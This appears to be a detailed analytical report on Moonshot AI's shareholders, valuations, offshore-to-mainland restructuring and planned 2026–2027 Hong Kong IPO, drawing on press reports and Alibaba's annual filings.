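The first report of an Alibaba investment came on 7 February 2024. Sun (2024), in *AGI Unicorn Moonshot AI Reportedly Secures $200 Million Financing*, relayed a claim by the Chinese outlet AI Tech Review that Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group were investing in Moonshot at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Moonshot would neither confirm nor deny it. Twelve days later, 36Kr reported a larger round of $1 billion at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The two valuations are compatible if the first was pre-money, since adding the $1 billion raised would bring it to $2.5 billion. AI Tech Review may have heard about an early version of the same deal.

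Alibaba did not respond to questions about Moonshot AI's funding round, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba leads record deal to create US$2.5bil China AI firm* (2024). It also did not immediately reply to the South China Morning Post, which it owns, for *Chinese start-up Moonshot AI raises US$1 billion in funding round*.

Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024), which covers the year to 31 March 2024, confirms that Alibaba invested $0.8 billion in Moonshot for a 36% stake. It describes the shares as preferred stock, whose holders are usually repaid before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or wound up. WireScreen wrote in August 2026 that no company had ever confirmed Alibaba's stake. That is wrong about 2024, though it may be true of later figures.

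Alibaba's figures, $0.8 billion for a 36% stake, imply that Moonshot was worth about $2.2 billion, less than the $2.5 billion the press reported. At $2.5 billion, $0.8 billion would have bought only 32%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even $0.85 billion for 35.5% implies a value of just $2.4 billion. Shares reserved for employees might explain it, since startups often quote a valuation that counts these shares before they are issued. If Alibaba's 36% left them out, a reserve of about 11% would reconcile the figures, but this is a guess.

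Just under half of Alibaba's investment took the form of credits for its cloud computing service, according to two people cited in *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, a Futu News copy of a Financial Times article. Alibaba put that part of the money in an escrow account, from which it could count it as revenue, instead of giving it to Moonshot. Alibaba declined to comment.

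The credits also mean Moonshot had spent less cash than its fundraising suggests. At the end of 2025, it had about $700 million less in the bank than it had raised. If nearly $400 million of that was credits, it had spent only about $300 million more cash than it had earned since its founding.

### Alibaba's stake by March 2026

Alibaba's later accounts don't give a new percentage for Moonshot. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Ant Group as its only "significant investment" on 31 March 2026, and its list of the year's material investments does not include Moonshot. Alibaba could still have held a stake, since a company of its size can own one worth billions of dollars without having to list it separately. It valued its holdings in private companies, not counting Ant, at 130.4 billion yuan (about $18.9 billion).

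Alibaba values most of its private holdings at their purchase price until a new transaction, such as a funding round, shows that their value has changed. It marked up such holdings by 39.4 billion yuan (about $5.7 billion) in fiscal 2026, compared with 8.3 billion the year before. Moonshot's rising valuation between December and February probably contributed to the increase, but the accounts do not break it down by company.

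If Alibaba had bought no more shares after March 2024, the funding rounds of August 2024, December 2025 and early 2026 would have reduced its 36% stake in Moonshot to roughly 25% to 27%, depending on whether the last round valued the company at $10 billion or $4.8 billion.

| Assumption about Alibaba's stake | Stake | Value if Moonshot was worth $18 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest reported estimate, "mid-teens" | About 15% | $2.7 billion |
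| Diluted by the known rounds, with no new purchases | 25% to 27% | $4.4 billion to $4.8 billion |
| Not diluted since 2024 | 36% | $6.5 billion |

Alibaba bought more shares, so the middle row is a cautious estimate. TechNode's *IDG leads $500m Series C for Moonshot AI, oversubscribed by Alibaba, Tencent* (2025) listed it among the existing backers in December's round, and Bloomberg's sources named it again in the early 2026 round. Its stake in March was therefore probably above 25%, unless it had sold shares or Moonshot had issued many to staff.

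The mid-teens figure for Alibaba's stake looks too low, and WireScreen gives no source for it. Assuming Alibaba bought no more shares, the May and July 2026 funding rounds would have diluted its stake to between 20% and 22% by the time of the study.

The 36% figure for Alibaba's stake is almost certainly too high for 2026. Webull's *AI Startup Moonshot Just Launched Its Record-Setting Kimi K3 Model* still gave it as the current stake in July. To stay at 36%, Alibaba would have had to buy 36% of the new shares in every round.

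### Tencent

Tencent probably invested in the summer of 2024. *Tencent, Alibaba Place Bets on Startups Racing to Become China's OpenAI* (Osawa and Liu) reported that Moonshot was discussing a round at a pre-money valuation of $3 billion with investors including Tencent. Moonshot raised $300 million that August at a valuation of about $3.3 billion, which matches the reported pre-money valuation plus the new money. The amount Tencent contributed is unknown.

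Tencent also took part in the next two rounds, but no source gives its share of either. WireScreen's study found a Tencent investment vehicle among the direct shareholders of Moonshot's mainland company but did not state its percentage. The study does not identify any of the other four investors as direct shareholders.

Moonshot was also one of Tencent's many AI investments. WireScreen studied five Chinese AI developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, and found that Tencent had invested directly or indirectly in all of them. By March 2026 Tencent already had stakes in two listed AI developers, so it could benefit from the high share prices in Hong Kong without a Moonshot IPO.

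### Meituan's early bet and its return in 2026

Meituan's venture arm, Long-Z, led the first part of Moonshot's October 2023 round, well before Alibaba invested. Long-Z is also called Longzhu, which The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026) translates as Dragon Ball.

Long-Z partner Xinyu Wang had been hiring from Chinese AI companies since 2021 to build an investment team, and approached Moonshot as soon as Yang opened it to outside investors. In ION Analytics' *Moonshot AI raises USD 1bn, takes on China’s tech giants*, Wang accepted that OpenAI might be better overall but thought Moonshot could excel in particular areas. The article doesn't report what Long-Z paid.

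Moonshot was valued at $300 million when it secured its initial funding and apparently at $1.5 billion just before Alibaba invested, so Long-Z probably invested at a valuation between the two. After dilution, each dollar it put in would have been worth about $5 to $27 at the $18 billion valuation of March 2026. On the same assumptions, Alibaba's 2024 investment would have grown about sixfold at most. An early investor like Long-Z therefore had a large profit to protect, even if its original investment was small.

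Long-Z invested again in the $2 billion round of May 2026, this time as the lead investor. It contributed $200 million, according to The Standard's *China AI startup Moonshot AI hits US$20 bln valuation after Meituan-led financing*. At a post-money valuation of $20 billion, that buys 1% of the company. Meituan's full stake would also include whatever Long-Z had kept from 2023. (Meituan's co-founder Wang Huiwen invested in Moonshot too, and TechNode lists him separately.)

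The evidence for Long-Z's part in this round is unusually good because a Long-Z representative confirmed it to Bloomberg, as The Edge Singapore reported on 7 May. The valuation came from a statement by HF Capital, a financial adviser to some of the investors. Moonshot did not respond. On 8 June, Bloomberg Law still described the round as about to close, so the money was slower to arrive than the headlines suggested.

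A lead investor normally negotiates the terms for everyone in a round, which gives it more influence than a 1% stake alone would. Long-Z may already have been negotiating in late March, when Moonshot's talks with CICC and Goldman became public. If so, it would have had good reason to ask how and when it could sell its shares. But nobody has reported such a conversation, and the fact that Long-Z led the May round isn't evidence that it shaped the IPO plan in March.

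### Xiaohongshu and 5Y Capital

Very little is on record about Xiaohongshu's investment in Moonshot. The earliest known report is 36Kr's story of 19 February 2024. TechNode's *Alibaba and Meituan back new Chinese AI startup valued at $2.5 billion* (2024) and Yicai's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot AI banks USD1 billion in latest fundraiser* both relayed it the next day, so all three count as one source. Moonshot did not comment to Yicai. None of the reports included the amount Xiaohongshu invested, and the company was private at the time, with no annual report in which to disclose the stake.

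Caixin supports 36Kr's account. In April 2026, it listed Xiaohongshu among the companies that had invested in Moonshot offshore through special-purpose vehicles, which are companies that exist only to hold an investment. The use of such vehicles is one reason an investor's own name can be missing from a register.

Xiaohongshu may not have paid in cash. Two people told the Financial Times in 2024 that it was offering AI startups extra promotion on its social network in exchange for shares. The newspaper did not report that Moonshot accepted such a deal, and Xiaohongshu did not respond to a request for comment. If Xiaohongshu paid with promotion, its stake could be valuable without being included in any total of the money Moonshot raised.

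5Y Capital is a venture firm led by Richard Liu, known for an early investment in the phone maker Xiaomi. It first appears in coverage of Moonshot's early 2026 round, when Bloomberg's sources named it alongside Alibaba and Tencent. No filing or press report gives the amount it invested, its stake or the entity it used. It could have bought shares earlier without anyone reporting it.

5Y and Tencent were also shareholders in StepFun, which took its first steps towards an H-share listing about a week after Bloomberg's Moonshot story. There is no evidence that either investor compared the two cases or advised Moonshot to do so, though they could have.

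### What the mainland register measures

According to its report, Alibaba invested in Moonshot AI Ltd. WireScreen's study covers the mainland operating company, Beijing Moonshot AI Co., Ltd. Most of the well-known investors held their shares offshore, so many of them do not appear in the mainland company's public register.

WireScreen found 13 direct shareholders on the mainland register on 6 August 2026. Yang held 51.8%, a growth fund 11.8% and a technology fund 4.0%. Tencent and nine individuals and partnerships held the rest. WireScreen does not name Alibaba among the shareholders, though Alibaba was probably Moonshot's largest outside investor.

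These percentages, like the 78.968% that Caixin reported for Yang in April, aren't shares of the whole Moonshot group. If Yang had owned 79% of the group, only about 21% would have been left for other shareholders, but Alibaba probably had at least 25%.

The fall in Yang's percentage between April and August is also too large to come from ordinary dilution alone. The May and July rounds each sold about 10% of Moonshot. If all that money had gone into the mainland company on the same terms, Yang's 79% would have dropped only to about 64%. The rest of the fall suggests that some investors had begun moving their stakes from the Cayman company to the mainland, as the planned restructuring would eventually require. Yang may instead have transferred some of his shares.

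Moonshot must disclose who owns it when it publishes a prospectus. Until then, its own filings will not settle these questions. If it lists through the mainland company, the public register will be much closer to a full list of its owners by the time the prospectus comes out.

### State money

WireScreen traced 18.1% of the mainland company to 18 government bodies, none of which is a direct shareholder. The researchers followed each fund or partnership on the register back to its own investors and multiplied the percentages at each step. For example, if a fund owns 10% of a company and a city government supplied half of the fund's money, the city's share is 5%.

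The largest of the 18 is the National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages China's national pension reserve, with 7.4%. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, and the central government body that oversees state-owned companies has 1.3%. The others have 1% or less each. WireScreen recorded state enterprises (4.5%) and government guidance funds (3.6%) separately and warned against adding the categories together.

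A share of this kind is mainly a claim on profits. Bodies that invest in a fund usually let its manager vote the shares, so an 18.1% share doesn't mean the government casts 18.1% of the votes. It also doesn't show that the 18 bodies act together, and many of them probably chose to invest in a fund rather than in Moonshot specifically.

However, some state investors did back Moonshot. On 19 May 2026, Yicai (2026) relayed a report that China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, and the Beijing AI Industry Fund had appeared on Moonshot's shareholder list. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) also named a fund under the state-owned Shanghai Guosheng Group. This does not contradict WireScreen's finding, because WireScreen does not classify state companies and funds as government bodies.

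The Next Web had already reported China Mobile's part in the round on 7 May. News of the updated shareholder list came out the same week Moonshot emailed shareholders to say it would dismantle its red-chip structure. The state money and the restructuring may be connected. In April, Caixin explained in its coverage of StepFun that state shareholders need approval for outbound investment if they hold their stakes through an offshore company, and that regulators ask why a company with so much domestic capital needs an offshore parent. Moonshot would have faced both problems once it took state money.

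State investors may have pushed Moonshot towards the mainland, or Moonshot may have decided to move first, making it easier for them to invest. Pressure from the CSRC was probably enough on its own to prompt the move, since it had begun well before May. The state investors appeared after the March talks with the banks, so they are unlikely to explain those talks.

CnTechPost, citing Bloomberg, reported that the restructuring would not affect Moonshot's access to dollar funds for the time being. In May, the company's shareholders included both Chinese state funds, for which a mainland company was convenient, and dollar funds, which generally preferred an offshore company.

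### The investors in Yang's previous company

Yang co-founded Recurrent AI, which sells AI services to businesses. According to Caproasia, he started it in 2016, and the same team founded Moonshot in 2023. In November 2024, Chinese media reported that several Recurrent investors had begun arbitration against him in Hong Kong. They objected that he had set up Moonshot and raised money for it before they had agreed to waive their rights. Moonshot's lawyers rejected the claim, and the press reported later that month that the investors had withdrawn it.

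A withdrawn claim does not prevent a listing, but a sponsor would still need to know whether the investors had signed a permanent release or could bring the claim again, whether anyone had promised them Moonshot shares, and whether any of Moonshot's early technology belonged to Recurrent. A company must disclose serious disputes in its prospectus, and a claim to a founder's shares could cast doubt on who controls the business.

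None of the March 2026 coverage of the bank talks mentions the dispute. If it was still unresolved, Moonshot would have had a reason to settle it before applying to list. It had no obvious effect on whether to list in Hong Kong or elsewhere, since any exchange would want to know who owned the founder's shares.

### What the investors could gain from a listing

The simplest benefit of an IPO for Moonshot's investors is the chance to sell their shares, which matters most to venture firms such as 5Y because they eventually have to return money to their own investors. Alibaba and Tencent have no such deadline. Alibaba bought more of MiniMax in that company's IPO and was still its largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%, in WireScreen's records for 6 August, about a month after the usual lock-up would have ended. Alibaba may have had similar plans for Moonshot.

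Alibaba also earns money from Moonshot as a supplier. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote in July 2026 that Moonshot had an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, which expected the companies it invested in to use its cloud. Those chips provided an important part of the computing power behind the Kimi models. Moonshot would probably use some of the money from an IPO to pay Alibaba for computing, but it would probably do the same with money from private investors, so this gives Alibaba no particular reason to prefer a listing.

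A listing might weaken Alibaba's position as a supplier, because public investors would give Moonshot another source of money. In 2024, one person with knowledge of the cloud deals told the Financial Times that startups had less power to negotiate prices because they depended on domestic internet companies for funding. Hong Kong's rules also treat a shareholder with 10% or more of the votes as a connected person, so Moonshot would have to disclose its larger dealings with Alibaba and get other shareholders' approval for some of them. Moonshot's rivals and Alibaba's other cloud customers could then learn something about the terms.

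Access to Moonshot's technology is a weaker motive for investing. Moonshot released K3 as an open-weight model, so Alibaba and Tencent can download it and run it on their own computers without owning shares. A shareholder might get earlier access or more help from Moonshot's engineers, but no report describes such an arrangement.

Alibaba and Tencent also compete with Moonshot. Alibaba launched its Qwen app, a personal assistant much like Kimi, in November 2025, and its annual report says it released three updates to the Qwen models in the three months before May 2026. A successful IPO would give Moonshot more money for chips and staff. If Kimi took customers from Qwen, Alibaba's stake in Moonshot would gain value, but with perhaps a quarter of the company, Alibaba would recover only part of its loss.

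Alibaba, Moonshot's largest outside investor, might have preferred to increase its stake rather than see an IPO, which would have made a full takeover more expensive and more public. Alibaba says in its annual report that it sometimes takes a minority stake in a company, works with it and later buys all of it. Nothing indicates that it wanted to buy Moonshot, and Yang's control would have been an obstacle.

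The wish to sell is the only one of these interests that favours Hong Kong over Shanghai. The five had mostly invested offshore, and shares traded in Hong Kong dollars would be easier for them to convert to cash outside the mainland. That advantage was greatest if Moonshot could keep its Cayman company, but whether it could was already in doubt by the time Bloomberg reported the talks. No source has shown that any of the five raised the point with Moonshot.

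## What happened to the plan from April to December 2026

Moonshot reportedly applied for a listing a little over five months after Bloomberg's story about the early talks. In that time, it began dismantling its offshore structure, and the valuation it was seeking from private investors nearly tripled. By early December 2026, it had not sold any shares to the public.

### Giving up on an exemption

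In the spring, Moonshot still hoped to list without dismantling its offshore structure. CnTechPost and TNW reported that it asked regulators for an exemption that would let it keep its VIE, but neither said when it made the request.

The Information reported that Moonshot and another startup, DeepRoute.ai, were considering incorporating in China because the CSRC had become less likely to approve IPOs by companies incorporated elsewhere. The story appeared the week the Chinese government ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal.

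StepFun had decided sooner to drop its offshore structure. Its backers include investment vehicles of Shanghai's city and district governments, and it concluded that a mainland structure suited such investors, according to Reuters' sources cited in Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026). Moonshot had raised much of its money offshore from internet companies and dollar funds, so it had more reason to ask for an exemption first.

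In the week of 18 May, Moonshot told its shareholders by email that it would begin dismantling the red-chip structure. Bloomberg inferred from the change of plan that Moonshot's chances of getting the exemption had become slim, though no report says that regulators had formally refused it.

Moonshot planned a joint venture, a mainland company with both Chinese and foreign shareholders, so that its dollar funds could keep their investments. Bloomberg's sources listed 5Y, IDG, HongShan, Capital Today, ZhenFund, Alibaba and Tencent among the company's backers. Unlike a VIE, a joint venture lets a foreign fund own part of the mainland business directly. But if the foreign ownership limit that had led MiniMax to use a VIE also applied to Kimi, Moonshot would have had to stay under it or, like MiniMax, move the licensed part of the business to another company. No report explains how Moonshot planned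 to handle this.

The exemption request suggests that Moonshot was serious about a listing by the spring, because a company that was only listening to bankers' pitches would have had little reason to raise its legal structure with regulators.

### The July resolution

Around 20 July, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had sent its investors a formal resolution on a Hong Kong listing and told them it could happen within six months (*China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, 2026). The Chinese outlet PEdaily had reported the possible timing on 18 July, one day after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

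K3 probably helped Moonshot sell the plan to investors, but it doesn't seem to have prompted the plan. Bloomberg's sources said the company had been preparing before the release and judged the time was right when its ARR reached $300 million in June.

The later filing supports them. Moonshot reportedly applied in the week of 31 August, so under the exchange's two-month rule it must have appointed a sponsor by about the start of July, more than two weeks before K3 came out. A&O Shearman's timeline allows 130 days between the kick-off meeting and the application, which would put Moonshot's kick-off in late April, about a month after the March story. In July, Bloomberg still wrote only that Moonshot had "held talks" with CICC and Goldman, which was probably out of date.

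Moonshot's mainland company became a joint-stock company in July. A mainland company must take this form before issuing H shares, so the change suggests that Moonshot intended to list the mainland company itself.

The resolution is the first reported step that formally involved Moonshot's investors. Moonshot needed their agreement, and the application in September suggests that enough of them agreed. No report says how Alibaba, Tencent or any other shareholder voted, or whether any of them asked for changes. According to Bloomberg, management prepared the listing and then asked the investors to approve it, although large shareholders may have discussed it privately long before.

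### A denial, then a filing

On 3 August, Chinese media reported that Moonshot would apply that month for a Hong Kong IPO and might raise about $3 billion. The Hong Kong business newspaper 香港商報 ran the headline *月之暗面否認本月內提交香港IPO申請* (2026), which says that Moonshot denied it would apply that month. But 李 (2026), in *月之暗面最早于本月提交香港IPO申请*, attributed the denial to a person familiar with the matter and said the company had not yet replied. The denial may have been less official than the headline suggests.

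A few days later, the Financial Times reported that Moonshot was bringing in state-backed investors in the hope of winning regulatory approval (relayed by 杨, 2026, in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*). This suggests that Moonshot wanted China Mobile and the other state investors, which had appeared among its shareholders in May, partly for their influence with regulators. Two of the newspaper's sources expected the listing in 2027, while a third thought it could come sooner if Moonshot resolved the regulatory problems.

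According to a Chinese IPO news outlet cited in the same article, Moonshot had told investors that its last private round would close on 27 August, that it would apply to list by 30 September, and that trading would begin at the end of 2026 or in the first quarter of 2027.

On 2 September, 晚点LatePost reported in *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* that Moonshot had confidentially submitted its A1, the exchange's application form, that week. The next day, Reuters also reported the filing, citing three sources of its own, according to DealStreetAsia. Moonshot neither confirmed nor denied it, and a confidential application leaves no public document to check.

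The reports differ on how much Moonshot wanted to raise.

| Report | Amount | Expected listing |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 3 September | $3 billion, from one source | Subject to regulatory approval |
| IFR, a capital-markets publication, early September | About $3 billion | Fourth quarter of 2026 or first quarter of 2027 |
| 金融界, a Chinese finance site, 4 September | Up to $5 billion | 2026 |
| Bloomberg, as cited in November | Up to $5 billion | First quarter of 2027 |

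The Standard relayed the IFR report. 金融界 gave the $5 billion figure in *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026). On the same day, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that Moonshot was still considering a listing of that size. The amounts are compatible if $3 billion was a working target and $5 billion a ceiling. Either would be several times what Zhipu or MiniMax raised in January. If Moonshot was worth $50 billion before the IPO, new shares worth $3 billion would make up 5.7% of the company afterwards, and $5 billion would make up 9.1%.

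Two more banks had joined CICC and Goldman by then. One of them, Bank of America, was the overall coordinator, a senior role in managing the share sale, according to 金融界. None of these reports names the sponsor.

### A possible second listing in Shanghai

On 10 September, reports said that Moonshot was also considering a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. DoNews' *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元*, a brief written by an AI model, said that Moonshot would list in Hong Kong first, in the first quarter of 2027 at the earliest, and in Shanghai later. The reported reasons were wider access to money, more influence in the market, and Hong Kong's weak AI shares and queue of applicants. Ruberry also pointed to Moonshot's need for cash.

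By September, Moonshot was removing the Cayman parent that had been an obstacle to a Shanghai listing, but it still planned to list in Hong Kong before Shanghai. The offshore parent therefore can't have been the only reason it chose Hong Kong.

Moonshot also could not assume that Shanghai was too small. Gordon wrote in July that the memory-chip maker CXMT was about to start trading there after an $8 billion IPO, well above the highest figure reported for Moonshot. Chip makers may attract more money in Shanghai than chatbot companies do, but CXMT's IPO made market size a weaker argument for Hong Kong than it had been in March. Better explanations are Hong Kong's foreign investors and the easier exit it offers shareholders who invested in dollars.

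### What private investors were paying

Moonshot kept raising private money throughout this period. The table separates completed rounds from talks and compares each valuation with the latest ARR reported for that date.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Status | Latest ARR | Valuation ÷ ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion, post-money | About to close on 8 June | $200 million (April) | 100 |
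| Early June | Up to $2 billion | $30 billion | Early talks | $200 million (April) | 150 |
| July | $3.5 billion | $35 billion, post-money | Closed | $300 million (June) | About 117 |
| Early September | No figure | $50 billion, pre-money | Still raising | $1 billion (August) | 50 |
| October | No figure | About $50 billion | Closed, according to Sacra | $1 billion (August) | 50 |

The early June row comes from Bloomberg's report in Bloomberg Law, which described the planned round as Moonshot's third financing in six months. Those talks probably led to the July round, which raised more money at a higher price than Moonshot had first sought.

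Reports of the July valuation differ. *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) cites one source who said the round had closed at $30 billion, while LatePost reported $35 billion post-money. Subtracting the $3.5 billion raised from LatePost's figure gives a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion, which Jiang's source may have been rounding.

Only Sacra reports that the $50 billion round closed, and it does not give the amount raised. If Sacra is right, the round closed at least a month after 27 August, the date Moonshot had reportedly given investors.

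Moonshot has raised at least $8.3 billion, not counting anything from the autumn. The May and July rounds brought in $5.5 billion, and earlier rounds at least $2.8 billion. China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) puts the total at over $5.5 billion "to date", which is about what the May and July rounds raised alone.

In March, Moonshot's $18 billion valuation was about 180 times its reported annual recurring revenue (ARR). By September, the valuation had nearly tripled to $50 billion while ARR had grown tenfold, which brought the multiple down to 50. An investor could reasonably have thought Moonshot a better buy at the higher valuation, if the ARR was accurate and would last.

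The $1 billion figure for August needs some caution because it comes from media reports of what Moonshot told investors while raising money. The same reports gave a goal of $2 billion by the end of the year. A machine-written DoNews brief gave $1 billion as the year-end forecast, but it probably confused the two targets, since Sacra and 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构* (2026) both give August.

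Moonshot's ARR more than tripled in about two months if both the June and August figures are right. The release of K3 makes that plausible. LatePost reported that Moonshot paused new subscriptions after the release to save computing power for existing customers, and that the company's president, Zhang Yutong, said ARR from businesses was growing several times over. Rivals were also growing quickly, and by August Zhipu's ARR was $1.6 billion and MiniMax's was over $800 million.

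LatePost also warned that companies use "ARR" to mean either recurring subscription income, which is fairly predictable, or all recent income, including one-off projects, scaled up to a full year. Moonshot has not published a definition, and income from the weeks after a popular release could be a poor guide to a full year.

### How the investors would move to the mainland

On 13 November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Moonshot was shutting down its Cayman company. The retelling by 钛媒体 (the Chinese name of TMTPost) describes the exchange in these steps:

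1. The Cayman company buys back the early investors' shares.
2. The investors put the money into the main operating company in mainland China and receive a stake in it.
3. The Cayman company stops operating.

Each investor is meant to end up with a similar stake in a different company, but whether that happens depends on the price at each step. A fund that bought 1% of Moonshot at its early 2024 valuation of $2.5 billion would have paid $25 million. If later rounds did not dilute that stake, it would be worth $500 million at a $50 billion valuation. The table shows four possible outcomes of the exchange.

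| Valuation used for the buyback | Fund receives | Valuation used for the new shares | Fund's new stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $50 billion | 1% |
| $2.5 billion | $25 million | $2.5 billion | 1% |
| $2.5 billion | $25 million | $50 billion | 0.05% |
| $50 billion, with 10% tax on the gain | $452.5 million | $50 billion | 0.905% |

In the third row, the two prices don't match, and the fund loses 95% of its stake. No investor would knowingly agree to that, but smaller mismatches could arise if months passed between the two steps or if the investors' shares carried different rights.

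Using today's valuation for both steps protects the stake but creates a paper gain of $475 million. The fund might owe tax on that gain, and the exchange would leave it no cash to pay with. The 10% rate in the table is only an example, since the actual tax would depend on the fund, its location and how the authorities view the transaction. At 10%, the fund in the last row would have to add $47.5 million of its own money to keep its full 1%.

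A buyback at today's valuation would also take a lot of cash. Alibaba alone probably held at least 20% of Moonshot after the July round, a stake worth about $10 billion or more at a $50 billion valuation. Moonshot had raised only $8.3 billion by then and had already spent some of it. The company would have to handle the investors in stages and reuse the same money, or choose a lower price for both steps. A price near what investors originally paid would take far less cash and show little gain, but tax authorities might not accept a sale so far below market value. None of the reports gives the price Moonshot used.

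The fund also faces currency risk because it receives dollars offshore but invests in a company whose shares are priced in yuan. If the yuan rose 1% between the buyback and the reinvestment, $500 million would buy about $5 million less of Moonshot. The fund must also make sure it can take its money out of China when it sells. The Journal reported that investors might keep the option of dealing in dollars through entities outside the mainland, which is consistent with Moonshot's promise in May that dollar funds could stay.

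The move would also subject investors to the one-year lock-up for mainland companies, so a fund that moved onshore before an early 2027 IPO could not sell its shares until early 2028.

### Had Moonshot finished before it applied?

Reports from September and November disagree about when Moonshot had to unwind its offshore structure. Two of Reuters' sources said the company "had to" do so before it filed. Osawa also used the past tense in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, writing that the company "went through an overhaul". A reader in early September could easily have concluded that the Cayman company was gone.

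A week later, DoNews reported that Moonshot had to complete the unwinding before the listing, rather than before the application, and had not finished. The DoNews brief was machine-written and would be weak evidence by itself, but the Journal's November report supports it, because the buybacks and reinvestments were apparently still under way more than two months after the filing.

The disagreement may arise partly because one word is used for several steps. Moonshot had to turn the mainland company into one that could list, end the VIE contracts, move the investors' stakes and close the Cayman company. It could have finished some of these steps by September and left others for later. The mainland register supports this reading. The fall in Yang's percentage suggests that some investors had moved their stakes by 6 August, less than four weeks before the reported application, but Alibaba,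 the largest outside investor, apparently had not.

Regulators could also let Moonshot apply before the work is complete, if it has a credible plan. The CSRC's review comes between the application and the hearing, so they could hold back the listing until Moonshot had carried out the plan.

Moonshot had most likely prepared the mainland company by September but had not moved all its investors. Reuters' sources may have been right that substantial restructuring had to come first, but their wording made the restructuring sound more complete than it was. It is also possible that Moonshot applied earlier than its advisers would have liked and had to keep updating the documents, although nobody has reported that the exchange returned the application.

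### The position in early December

Moonshot remains a private company. There are no reports that the CSRC has completed its review, the exchange has held a hearing, or the banks have started taking orders. According to the latest reports, Moonshot aims to list in the first quarter of 2027 and might raise up to $5 billion, but it has not confirmed the date or the amount.

By A&O Shearman's timeline, an application on 2 September could have led to trading around 21 November. Moonshot missed that date, but the restructuring alone could explain why. Caixin estimated that an unwinding would take six to twelve months, which, counted from the May email, means finishing between mid-November 2026 and mid-May 2027. To list in the first quarter of 2027, Moonshot would have to finish near the faster end of that range.

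The last private round may also have delayed the listing, because the exchange requires a 120-day wait after a late pre-IPO investment. If Sacra is right that the $50 billion round closed in October, the earliest permitted trading date would fall between 30 January and 1 March 2027, depending on the day it closed. That range fits the reported target well, and it would rule out the six-month schedule Moonshot gave investors in July, which would have ended in mid-January.

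Moonshot will also have to deal with two new allegations in its prospectus. Sacra reports that Anthropic accused it in September of unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the output of another company's model without permission. In October, The Information reported that output from OpenAI's Astra had helped Moonshot develop Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had not publicly addressed either allegation by late November. The sponsor will have to investigate both, because a dispute over how Moonshot built its models could affect its overseas revenue, which overtook domestic revenue in February. More than 70% of new users after K3's release came from outside China.
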